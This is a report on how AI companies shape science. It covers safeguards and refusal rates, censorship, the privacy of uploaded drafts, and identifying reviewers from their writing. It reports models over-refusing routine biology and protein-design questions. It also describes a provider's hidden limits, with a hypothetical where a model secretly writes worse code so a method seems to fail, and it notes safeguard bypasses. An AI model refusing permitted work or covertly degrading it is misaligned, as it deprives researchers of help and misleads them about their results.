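The commentary *We need to rein in AI's gatekeeping of science* argues that such recommendations are a greater threat than AI's role in writing. So far, the bias doesn't clearly appear in published reference lists. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who started using LLMs then cited slightly newer and less-cited work, perhaps because they used AI search or chose among the suggestions themselves. The models in both experiments came from several competing companies, and some were open-weight, so the bias doesn't seem to depend on who owns them.

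### Rules about dangerous research

Providers also deliberately limit what their models will help with. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked the model from answering almost all questions about biology. A smaller AI system, called a classifier, checked each request and sent any it flagged to a weaker model. Silicon Canals reported that these included routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer.

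Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the safeguards deliberately cover some requests that are probably harmless. The company's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. Harmful and beneficial requests can also look the same. For example, researchers have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

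In August, the company retrained the classifier, which then rerouted about 85% fewer biology requests. The change mostly helped students, patients and doctors. Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. Scientists can now apply for fuller access to some models through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI also offers selected institutions a less restricted service. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* page acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

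bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) gives an example from two researchers, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick. They asked several models how saponin, a soap-like substance, breaks open human cells so that laboratories can find the microbes in a patient's sample. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered and scored 75% from Quick, who wrote the question. Four open-weight models also answered, scoring between 60% and 85%. This was a single question with a single marker, but the refusal of such an ordinary laboratory question is hard to justify, especially when other models would answer it for a few cents.

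Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, ran a much larger test in *RefusalBench* in May, before Fable 5's release. They wrote 47 sets of three questions about protein design. The questions in each set described the same kind of task but had different targets. In one set, the task was to design a molecule that binds to a human protein, a tuberculosis protein or a bacterial toxin.

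Across 19 models, refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. After allowing for the task and risk level, the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. At that ratio, if the other models refused 20% of a set of questions, Anthropic's would refuse 84%. Only four of the models were Anthropic's, so the multiple could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 78.

Refusing more questions didn't always make a model better at telling risky ones from harmless ones. The gap between Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rates for risky and harmless questions was 65% smaller than with earlier versions, and the model was no better at catching the risky ones. But a model that answers everything isn't a good alternative. DeepSeek V3.2 almost never refused the research questions, but it also refused only one of 75 requests the team had designed to be plainly harmful, while Anthropic's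 models refused all 75. Choosing an open-weight model doesn't guarantee answers either, since Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese open-weight developer Moonshot AI, had the highest refusal rate.

A company's rules for using its model can directly affect scientific writing. In September 2026, Anthropic reported blocking accounts in five cases where working scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) describes one case that involved help with a grant application to study how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. The users had got round Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work, but Anthropic said it couldn't be certain whether they intended harm. A private company was therefore deciding, on incomplete evidence, whether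 a scientist should get help applying for research money.

An author who gets a refusal, or a notice that another model has taken over, knows to look elsewhere. Anthropic did not tell users when its original limits on help with AI development affected them. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the company's list of methods. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, adjust a small part of the model, or use "steering vectors" to push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction. Jakesch and colleagues also altered the prompt to give their assistant an opinion.

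Hidden limits of this kind could put a false result into a paper. Suppose a researcher has a new method for training language models and asks Fable 5 to write the code for testing it. The code runs, but Fable 5 has deliberately made it worse, so the method performs badly and the researcher reports that it doesn't work. Nothing in the conversation would have given the researcher a reason to check the code.

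### Pressure from governments and customers

Governments can change a model's answers by pressuring its provider. A US order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

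Anthropic said the technique had produced only routine defensive security work and that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. A geneticist fixing a data-analysis script might therefore get an answer from a weaker model because of a dispute about cybersecurity. The geneticist would see a notice of the switch, but would have to read the company's announcements to learn of the government's role.

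China's government regulates content more directly. Since 2023, it has required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and many services to pass a security assessment before release. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the American ones less than 3%.

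Pan and Xu considered whether censored training text alone could explain the Chinese models' refusals. If so, the models should have refused far fewer questions in English than in Chinese. They did refuse fewer in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The Chinese and American models also differed less on less sensitive topics. Among the Chinese models, ChatGLM refused the fewest questions. The version tested was released before the rules took effect, but the model's academic origins could also explain why it refused less often. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove that the rules caused the refusals.

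A historian using one of these models would notice a refusal and probably some of the false answers. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Omissions are harder to catch. When asked about internet censorship, a model replied that the government manages the internet according to law, but left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. An author who knew little about China could turn that answer into a fluent but misleading background paragraph. If a developer has trained such omissions into an open-weight model, running it on a university's own machines won't remove them.

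In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and measured how favourable the descriptions were. The results differed between world regions and between languages, and even American models differed from one another on progressive values. These differences matter more for a paper on elections than for one on enzymes. They could come from company policy, the raters' opinions or the training text, and the descriptions alone can't show which.

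Customers pushed Anthropic in the opposite direction from the US government. After the protests over Fable 5's hidden limits, the company made the limits visible. According to Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Anthropic had hidden them because people can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one takes longer to make robust. A hidden safeguard could be narrower and ready sooner, but researchers can't correct for a restriction they don't know about.

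### Has a provider steered the literature?

None of these studies or incidents shows a provider deliberately steering the conclusions of published science. Naaman's group showed that a slanted assistant can influence its users, but the researchers had added the slant themselves. Pan and Xu examined models' answers, not papers written with their help. Blocking questions about viruses can change what scientists work on, but it doesn't push them towards a particular finding.

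Fable 5's hidden limits are the closest case to a model's owner influencing what scientists write. Anthropic chose to weaken the model's help with research in a field where it competes, and not to tell the people affected. But its stated aim was to avoid speeding up AI development by others, not to promote a conclusion, and no published paper is known to be wrong as a result. Anthropic also disclosed the limits itself.

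Outsiders could test a model for slants that its owner hasn't disclosed. Suppose auditors write 1,000 sentences criticising a company's products and 1,000 making the same criticisms of a rival's, then ask the company's model to edit them all. If it softens 35% of the criticisms of its owner's products and 30% of those of the rival's, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in fifty. A single author would be unlikely to notice the slant, because in a draft with three such sentences about the owner's products, the model would soften an average of 1.05 instead of 0.9.

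The auditors would also need to run the same sentences through the rival's model. If both models are more lenient toward the same company, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as training text that praises that company, than an owner's influence.

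## What does science expose by sending its drafts to AI companies?

An author who asks a chatbot to correct a paragraph sends that paragraph to the provider, often before anyone outside the research team has read it. What the provider may do with the text depends mainly on the type of account. Whether the author pays matters less than many authors probably assume.

### From the author's screen to the provider's servers

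In an ordinary chat, the provider receives whatever the author types or uploads. A writing tool with a built-in model can send much more. OpenAI's *Introducing Prism* (2026) describes a model that works inside the manuscript, with access to its equations, references and structure, so an author who asks it to fix one sentence may send OpenAI much of the paper. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, the company also collects users' names, IP addresses and the time of each request. Its records can therefore connect a draft to a person and a date.

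OpenAI stores conversations from personal accounts until the user deletes them. Deletion takes up to 30 days, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, with exceptions for security, legal duties and text the company has already separated from the user's account. Files that ChatGPT has saved to the user's library stay there even after the user deletes the chat. OpenAI may therefore still have a scientist's manuscript after the scientist deletes the conversation in which they uploaded it.

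People may also read the text. OpenAI lets some staff and contractors view users' content to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It logs each access and asks users not to enter sensitive information that they wouldn't want "reviewed or used". Google gives a similar warning about confidential information in Gemini. Both warnings often apply to unpublished results.

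The text can also leave the company. OpenAI's policy lets it share users' data with governments when the law requires. It may also share data with authorities, "industry peers" or others if it decides, in its "sole discretion", that someone has broken its terms. If OpenAI were sold or went bankrupt, its successor could receive the data.

### What the type of account changes

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train its models on text from free and paid personal accounts unless the user opts out, and opting out covers only new conversations. By default, OpenAI does not train on content from Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts, or from software that connects to its models through the API. Institutions with Enterprise or Edu accounts also decide how long OpenAI keeps their content. A professor who pays for ChatGPT Plus usually has weaker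 default protection than a student whose university bought ChatGPT Edu.

OpenAI has made an exception for some academics. In November 2026, its *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced free ChatGPT Plus accounts for up to 200,000 researchers. The company won't train on content from these accounts by default.

Anthropic trains on conversations from personal accounts only if the user allows it. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may then keep them for up to five years in "de-identified" form. A user who later withdraws permission can't remove the text from models already trained on it. Anthropic also keeps conversations for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag them as breaking its rules. Its classifiers have mistaken routine biology for dangerous work before, so they could plausibly flag a harmless draft about viruses.

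| Account | Does the provider train on the text? | How long does it keep the text? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until deletion, then up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Not by default | The institution decides |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Only if the user allows it | Until deletion, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training |
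| Claude for organisations | No | Up to 30 days through the API, with exceptions |
| Gemini, personal | It may use the text to improve its services | Up to three years if a human reviewer has seen it |

The entries for Claude's organisational accounts combine the 30-day limit in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* with a clause from the company's commercial terms, as quoted by the software guide AI Productivity. The three-year figure for Gemini comes from an older version of Google's notice, reported by Gizmodo. Under that version, deleting a conversation did not delete the copy a reviewer had seen.

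OpenAI built Prism for scientists and made it free, but its privacy terms were weaker than those of an institutional account. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting and Getting Help in Prism* says the company keeps logs "for a period" to improve the product. Prism offers no mode that prevents storage and human review, and no way to keep data within the European Union. Only people with personal accounts could use it, so a university couldn't bring it under its own contract. OpenAI will close Prism on 1 January 2027 and then delete the data, according to the Japanese software site 窓の杜's *OpenAI、科学論文執筆環境「Prism」を2027年1月1日で終了* (2026). Authors can export their manuscripts before then, but the export leaves out their co-authors' comments.

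With an institutional account, the institution's administrators may be able to read what its scientists write. The account also protects only the text sent through it, so if one co-author pastes a shared draft into a personal account, the provider may still be able to train on it.

### What an exposed draft could cost

Many drafts expose very little. An astronomer who plans to post a preprint next week, for example, will soon make most of the same information public. The stakes are higher when a result is months from publication, or when the text contains information the author has no right to share.

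A scientist who sends a draft to an AI company may worry that a rival will get the idea first. A model is unlikely to reproduce one scientist's finding for another, since a single draft is a tiny part of its training text, but the author couldn't check. The company itself may be a more realistic rival. OpenAI now publishes research in mathematics, including the 722 manuscripts it released at once, and mathematicians may be typing half-finished proofs into ChatGPT. The release isn't evidence that OpenAI used anyone's drafts, but the default terms for personal accounts allow training on them, so a mathematician can't rule it out by reading the policy.

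Pasting a draft into a chatbot could also put a patent at risk. In Europe, an inventor generally has to apply for a patent before the invention becomes public, while US law allows a year's grace after the inventor's own disclosure. Pasting the draft probably doesn't make the invention public, because the staff and contractors who can read the text have duties of confidentiality. But someone challenging the patent could point out that the inventor let the company train on the text despite its warning not to enter anything sensitive.

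Research participants have more to lose than authors do, and they don't choose the software. People who agreed to let a university study their medical records may not have agreed to let an AI company store them. US hospitals generally need a special contract before another company can handle their patients' data. OpenAI offers one to healthcare customers, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, but that contract won't cover a doctor who uses a personal account to polish a case report.

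Some engineering research also falls under export controls, which can treat sending technical data abroad, or showing it to a foreign national, as an export. OpenAI stores personal users' content in the United States "and around the world", so an engineer who pastes a controlled design into a personal account can't tell where it will go. Eligible institutions can choose to store their data in one of ten locations, including Europe, Japan and the United States, but that choice may not determine who is allowed to read it.

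### Manuscripts under review

A peer reviewer who uploads a manuscript to an AI tool risks exposing someone else's work, usually without asking. In June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques, because nobody could guarantee where the text would go. That December, the National Science Foundation told reviewers not to upload proposals to AI tools it hadn't approved. Elsevier and other publishers have told reviewers the same about manuscripts. These rules protect confidentiality during review, but authors can still upload their own drafts.

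Many reviewers seem to use AI anyway. For *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected 1,559 recent peer reviews from 47 journals that publish them. A detector classified 770, about half, as AI-generated. A model can't write a useful review without the paper or detailed notes on it, so many of these reviewers probably uploaded the manuscript. Some may have had permission or used a model on their own computers, and some of the papers may already have been online as preprints.

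An editor might even be able to tell which company received the manuscript. In tests on news articles, stories and opinion pieces, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified the company behind 98% of texts generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Desai and colleagues didn't test this on peer reviews, and an editor who tried it would have to send the review to an AI company too.

### Recognising an author from one text

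Journals usually hide reviewers' names from authors, and in double-blind review they also hide authors' names from reviewers. Desai and colleagues tested whether AI models could identify who wrote an anonymous text. They gave each model one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no other samples of anyone's writing.

Their strongest test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for the 2020 meeting of ICML, a machine learning conference. The conference had never published the reviews or revealed who wrote them, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, did so for 49%, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%.

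If a paper receives three reviews and a model has an independent 55% chance of identifying each reviewer, the model has a 91% chance (1 − 0.45³) of identifying at least one. The paper's author would still have to guess which of the three names were right, but the model's stated confidence helps. When Fable 5.2 reported a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time.

Machine learning researchers are probably easier to recognise than most scientists because so much of their writing is online. The 1,559 journal reviews came from other fields. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in only 17% of them when the reviewer hadn't cited their own work, partly because so many of the reviews were AI-generated. The figure was 80% for the 106 reviews that did contain such a citation, and 78% for a small set from *Nature* and its sister journals, whose reviewers tend to be prominent.

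Accuracy depends heavily on how familiar the person's writing is to the model. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated most familiar, and none of those by people it rated unfamiliar. A graduate student who criticises a famous professor's paper is therefore safer for now than another famous professor would be. That protection may not last, since newer models recognise more people and the student will presumably publish more.

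Models can also identify who wrote a paper, partly from its subject alone. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each of 34 recent papers on language processing and asked for two researchers who worked on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time from the keywords, and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. Given the full text and asked directly who wrote the paper, it named an author 76% of the time. The sample is small, and naming any one of the co-authors counted as success. Still, the result suggests that hiding an author's style would not restore anonymity, because the title and abstract are often enough to identify an author.

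Authors could be identified despite double-blind review long before chatbots. Desai and colleagues cite a 2003 study that identified authors 40% to 45% of the time from their citations alone, and later work that reached 73% using papers' text and references. But many earlier methods required a list of candidates and some technical skill. Now an annoyed author needs only a chatbot, and the models Desai and colleagues tested rarely refused to answer.

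Having an AI model rewrite a text gives its writer some protection against being identified, though more for reviewers than for authors. When one model rewrote a set of private reviews to disguise their style, the share that Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon could attribute fell from about 41% to 15%. For papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%. Models correctly named the reviewers behind 1% to 4% of the journal reviews that looked AI-generated. Uniform prose therefore benefits reviewers who fear retaliation, but most of them would have to send a confidential review to an AI company to get it.

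These results also show that de-identification offers limited protection. A company can remove the name and account number from a stored draft, but its own model may be able to identify the author from the subject and style. OpenAI promises not to re-identify such data unless the law requires it, so the author's anonymity depends partly on the company keeping that promise. Desai and colleagues sent the ICML reviews to AI services without the reviewers' names, then found that the text was often enough to identify the reviewer. They had chosen services that either stored nothing or had terms that excluded training on the reviews.

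### One provider, many institutions

When many institutions use the same provider, one legal demand can cover text from all of them. In May 2025, the court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered personal accounts but not Enterprise or Edu ones, and OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September. OpenAI told users that the order didn't change whether it trained on their text. Later in the case, the court ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper and other plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Scientists with no connection to the lawsuit had no way to keep drafts they had deleted out of the sample.

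Technical faults can spread just as widely. On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took the service offline and reported that the bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. In Prism, some users found that their text had disappeared or gone back to an earlier version when the outside company that saved their manuscripts couldn't keep up with a surge in use. OpenAI has since moved the saving to its own system and added regular backups. None of these incidents is known to have leaked an unpublished manuscript.

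A large theft of scientific drafts from an AI company is still hypothetical. These companies may well protect drafts better than university laboratories do. OpenAI encrypts its institutional customers' data and pays outside auditors to check its security, while a laboratory may keep its drafts on a shared computer that nobody has updated for years.

Suppose 100 universities each store their own drafts, and each has a 2% chance of a serious breach in any year. On average, two universities a year would have their drafts exposed. If all 100 moved to one provider with a 0.5% chance of a breach, the average would fall to half a university a year, but a single breach would expose the drafts of all 100 at once. The provider is also a more attractive target than any one university, so its chance of a breach may not stay that low. This risk comes from sharing a provider and would be much the same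 if a government owned it.

A shared model can also spread corrupted information. If someone tampers with a data set or document that the model learns from or consults, every laboratory that uses the model may repeat the same wrong answer. A model that has already learned the error can keep repeating it after the source is corrected, until the provider fixes the model.

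## What power do AI companies gain over research that depends on them?

Scientists who dislike an AI provider's terms can stop using its tools, so the provider's power over them depends on how hard it is to stop. Stopping gets harder as people learn a tool, keep shared work in it and forget how they worked without it. Economists call this kind of dependence on a supplier lock-in.

### Eleven months of Prism

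OpenAI launched Prism on 27 January 2026 as a free workspace for writing papers in LaTeX, the typesetting system that most mathematicians and physicists use. The company had bought a LaTeX editor, Crixet, and added its own GPT-5.2 model. Anyone with a personal ChatGPT account could create unlimited projects and invite unlimited co-authors. OpenAI planned to offer more powerful AI features through its paid plans later.

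A free workspace with unlimited co-authors spreads easily, because when one researcher starts a paper there, the rest of the team has a reason to open accounts. Once several people are editing and commenting in the same project, it is inconvenient for any of them to leave unless the others do too.

OpenAI kept changing Prism. In March it replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.3, Neowin (2026) reported, and Prism gained the ability to run code, analyse data and refine the results automatically. *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop*, published by The Decoder, reports that the head of OpenAI's science division left in April and that the company moved Prism and its team into Codex, its coding product. By early November OpenAI had announced that it would close Prism on 1 January 2027, just over eleven months after the launch. According to 窓の杜, it has published a guide for moving projects to Codex,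 so users who follow it will still depend on an OpenAI product.

Authors can take their papers elsewhere. Prism exports a project as a ZIP file, without co-authors' comments, and any LaTeX editor can open the documents because they are plain text. OpenAI's help page said that Prism did not yet connect to Git, the system programmers use to synchronise copies of a project and keep its history, so maintaining a second copy outside Prism took some effort. The built-in assistant ran on OpenAI's models, and the page listed no way to substitute another company's, but authors could still paste text into another assistant, such as Claude.

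Prism is therefore weak evidence of lock-in, since most authors could probably move a paper in an afternoon. It is better evidence that scientists have little say in how long a free tool lasts. Two months' notice is enough for an author who sees it, but someone on leave until January could return to find a draft gone. OpenAI also withdrew its Atlas browser after ten months (Hale, *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*, 2026). It plans to retire Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular tasks (THE Journal, *OpenAI Getting Rid of Custom GPTs and Moving to Plugin Architecture*, 2026). A laboratory that built one to check drafts against its house style will have to move it to the new plugin system or do without.

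### What it costs to leave

A simple calculation shows how much a provider can gain from lock-in. Suppose a rival charges *c* a year for an equally good tool, moving to it costs a researcher *S* once, and the researcher expects to need such a tool for *T* years. The researcher saves nothing by moving as long as the current provider's yearly price, *p*, satisfies

*p* ≤ *c* + *S*/*T*

If moving takes ten hours of work worth $50 an hour, the cost of moving, *S*, is $500. If the rival charges $200 a year, the current provider can charge up to $300 a year for five years without losing the customer, because the extra $100 a year adds up to $500.

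A company that expects to collect that $500 later can spend almost as much now to attract the researcher, for example by giving the tool away. Low prices are therefore poor evidence against lock-in, because companies competing for customers they hope to keep would also charge little at first.

The providers are currently generous. In July 2026 OpenAI offered 100,000 academics free access through 2027, explaining in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) that the benefits of advanced AI "should not be concentrated in a few companies and well-resourced labs". More than 13,000 people applied, for themselves and up to 52,000 colleagues, and OpenAI allocated the first 10,000 seats by lottery. Anthropic is offering up to 10,000 heads of non-profit laboratories free standard seats and the option to buy premium ones for $15 a month, according to Torres (2026)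 in *No. 024*.

A donor can change the terms of a gift. Under the July programme, each recipient could invite four collaborators, and Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported that the programme would provide OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. The grants that OpenAI announced in November can benefit more researchers, but each is smaller, covering two collaborators and providing ChatGPT Plus, one of the company's cheaper paid plans.

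Leaving an AI company is harder for researchers who have lost the skill to work without its tools, and exporting their data doesn't restore that skill. The best evidence of such loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help spot precancerous growths. When working without the AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall.

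Nobody has shown a comparable loss in scientific writing. Experienced authors may be at less risk than students because they had the skill to begin with. Some doctoral students who now write their dissertations with AI may never have written a long Discussion section without it.

### Licences for whole universities

When a university buys one provider's product for everybody, that product becomes the default. DeHoyos writes in *A dirty secret in disguise*, a student opinion piece, that California State University signed a $17 million contract with OpenAI in January 2025, covering all 23 campuses, without its faculty's consent. Hyson (2026) reports in *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* that the university now has a three-year, $39 million contract, which students in San Diego want it to cancel.

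The University of California, a separate system, has a newer contract that costs only $1.2 million a year, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). The contract covers more than 300,000 students and 265,000 faculty and staff (Faisal, *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex*, 2026), so it costs about $2 per person a year. Faculty leaders had asked the university to wait, and LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that faculty called the deal "unwise".

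California State pays an average of $13 million a year, about eleven times what the University of California pays. The contracts may not include the same amount of use, so the real gap could be smaller. But if prices are falling quickly, a customer with a three-year contract can't easily benefit from the lower prices.

The University of California will have to negotiate again by December 2027, when its contract ends. By then, half a million people will have had a year to get used to ChatGPT. Scientists there can still choose Claude or Gemini, but they may have to pay for it themselves, and a personal account usually protects unpublished drafts less well than an institutional one. Scientists who are more careful about confidentiality therefore have more reason to stay with the university's provider.

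Having alternatives could help the university limit what OpenAI charges. LAist's *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reports that the University of California and the state's community colleges are discussing expanding their own AI systems to save money and avoid security risks. Such a system could improve the university's bargaining position even if few scientists used it, as long as OpenAI believed they would switch.

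### Choosing who gets a model

A provider can also refuse to sell. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking software developers there from using its models. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban on China to companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. A laboratory in Munich could lose access because of who owns it. Anthropic's reasons were that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use its models to build competing ones.

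These restrictions haven't kept Chinese scientists from using AI to write, since LLM assistance is about twice as common in their biomedical papers as in American ones. But a regional ban might still block their access to the best model for a difficult proof or analysis.

Scientists in favoured countries may also have to wait. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The company said the model was so good at hacking that defenders needed time to secure their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives this argument some support. It examined the public evidence and found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws, though the model's practical advantage in finding them was unclear. But the restriction also made scientists in unrelated fields such as biology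 wait about two months for Fable 5, a model of the same class with more safeguards.

In November, Anthropic went further. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Scientists keep the models they already have, but the next one has no fixed release date. Anthropic's own staff will wait only 14 days before using each new model for research on AI capabilities. If a model took six months to reach the public, AI researchers at Anthropic would have more than five months' head start over those at universities.

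Rivalry between companies can also interrupt access to models. Cursor is a programming tool that offers models from several companies. After SpaceX, which has its own AI division, bought Cursor, OpenAI planned to stop supplying it directly on 12 November 2026 (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*). Customers could still connect their own OpenAI accounts, but they would lose some features. A scientist who picks a tool because it offers many models is relying on agreements among competing companies.

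AI companies also have influence as sponsors. In September, OpenAI withdrew its support for the Caltech Mathathon, an event where 100 teams would propose responsible ways to use AI in mathematics. *OpenAI Is Beefing With Mathematicians, Will No Longer Sponsor Caltech 'Mathathon'* (McKay, 2026) describes an earlier open letter in which current and former Caltech mathematicians accused AI firms of misinforming people about the goals of mathematical research. Some of the critics may have been glad to see OpenAI go, so this isn't clear evidence of retaliation. Still, anyone organising a similar event with an AI company's money now has a reason to worry about what participants say in public.

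### When a model disappears

On 1 April 2027, OpenAI will remove GPT-5.1 and two other models from its API, the service that lets other software use its models, according to Digital Matters' *The Next OpenAI API Shutoff* (2026). GPT-5.1 will have been out for less than 17 months, and a paper can easily take longer than that to go from first draft to publication.

Companies retire models mainly to save money and effort. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Anthropic says in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost of serving models to the public rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. It promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, but doesn't promise that outsiders will be able to use them.

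*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three obstacles that researchers studying language models face in drawing reliable conclusions from closed ones.

The "versioning problem" is that a model can change while its name stays the same. When researchers tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could identify prime numbers, the June 2023 versions differed from the March versions by as much as 60%. A result from March could be badly wrong about the product in June. Once a company retires a version, nobody can repeat an experiment that used it. Providers could fix much of this by letting researchers select an exact version and guaranteeing access to it for a reasonable time, but Michaelov and colleagues know of none that does.

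Researchers who use a closed model also can't tell which part of the product caused a result. Michaelov and colleagues call this the "credit assignment problem". A chatbot may combine a language model with hidden instructions, filters, web search and other software. If the chatbot does well at arithmetic, its language model may have learned arithmetic, or the company may have connected it to a calculator. Fable 5's safeguards complicate this further by passing some questions to a weaker model.

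The "information restriction problem" is that closed products often show researchers only the finished text. Suppose a study tests whether a model can diagnose disease. Doctors would want to know how confident the model is, and most methods of estimating this use the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. A closed chatbot doesn't reveal these probabilities. Researchers can ask it how confident it is, but the number it gives may not match them.

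Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for some purposes. One example is enough to prove that a model can do something, even if the model later changes. Closed models can also propose solutions that researchers then check by other means. But comparing two models is reliable only if the provider solves the versioning and credit assignment problems. Studying a model's internal workings requires its weights and, for some questions, its training data or code.

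### What carries over to writing

Michaelov and colleagues explicitly leave out the use of models to prepare papers, because they are concerned with conclusions about how models behave. Someone who uses ChatGPT to polish a paper about mice draws no such conclusion. Other scientists need to be able to repeat the mouse experiment but don't need to repeat the polishing, and the sentences stay in the paper after OpenAI retires the model. Polishing resembles one of the uses Michaelov and colleagues accept, since the author can check each suggested sentence against the data. This is a safeguard only if the author does check and notices when the model has deleted a qualifier such as "perhaps".

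Version changes can also disrupt how a laboratory edits its papers. A laboratory might spend a week finding instructions that make a model fix grammar without strengthening claims. After an update, the same instructions might work less well, and nobody would know until someone compared the drafts again. Users got a new model less than six weeks after Prism launched.

Hidden components also limit what authors can disclose. A statement such as "We used ChatGPT for language editing" identifies the product, but not the model that edited the text or the instructions the company had added.

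The argument applies fully to studies of LLM-assisted writing, because they do draw conclusions about models. Miletić and Falk, Cong and Zhu, and Sourati and colleagues all used GPT-3.5 to revise text, and the two versions of GPT-3.5 in the prime-number test are no longer available. Other researchers can run similar experiments on newer models, but if the results differ, they will struggle to tell whether the original finding was wrong or the models have changed. Much of the evidence that AI makes prose more uniform will therefore be useful for only a limited time.

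Writing tools increasingly do some of the science too. After the March update, a scientist could have Prism analyse the data, draw the figure and describe it in the text. If the analysis relies on a model's own judgement, such as sorting interview answers into categories, the paper's results depend on that model as well as its wording does. Readers then have the same reasons as Michaelov and colleagues to ask exactly which model the scientist used and whether they can still run it.

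### Scientists have depended on publishers before

Commercial publishers have had great power over science for decades. In 2024 the division of RELX that includes Elsevier made an operating profit of £1.17 billion on revenue of £3.05 billion, a margin of 38%. The margin is high partly because publishers don't pay researchers to write or review papers, and partly because one paper can't substitute for another. A library that cancels a journal can't replace next month's article on a rare disease with a cheaper one.

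Universities can still sometimes resist. The University of California let its contract with Elsevier lapse in 2019 and held out for two years, until the company agreed to terms that made the university's own research free to read. Until then, the university's scientists had to get new Elsevier papers from preprint servers, other libraries or the authors.

Publishers now also license their content to AI companies. Informa, which owns Taylor and Francis, announced a deal with Microsoft in May 2024 that included an initial payment of more than $10 million. Wiley earned $23 million from licensing content for AI in its 2024 financial year and $40 million in the next. Many authors had signed their rights over to their publishers, so the publishers didn't need to ask their permission. A university may therefore pay the scientists who write a paper, pay a publisher for access to it, and then pay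 an AI company for a model trained on it.

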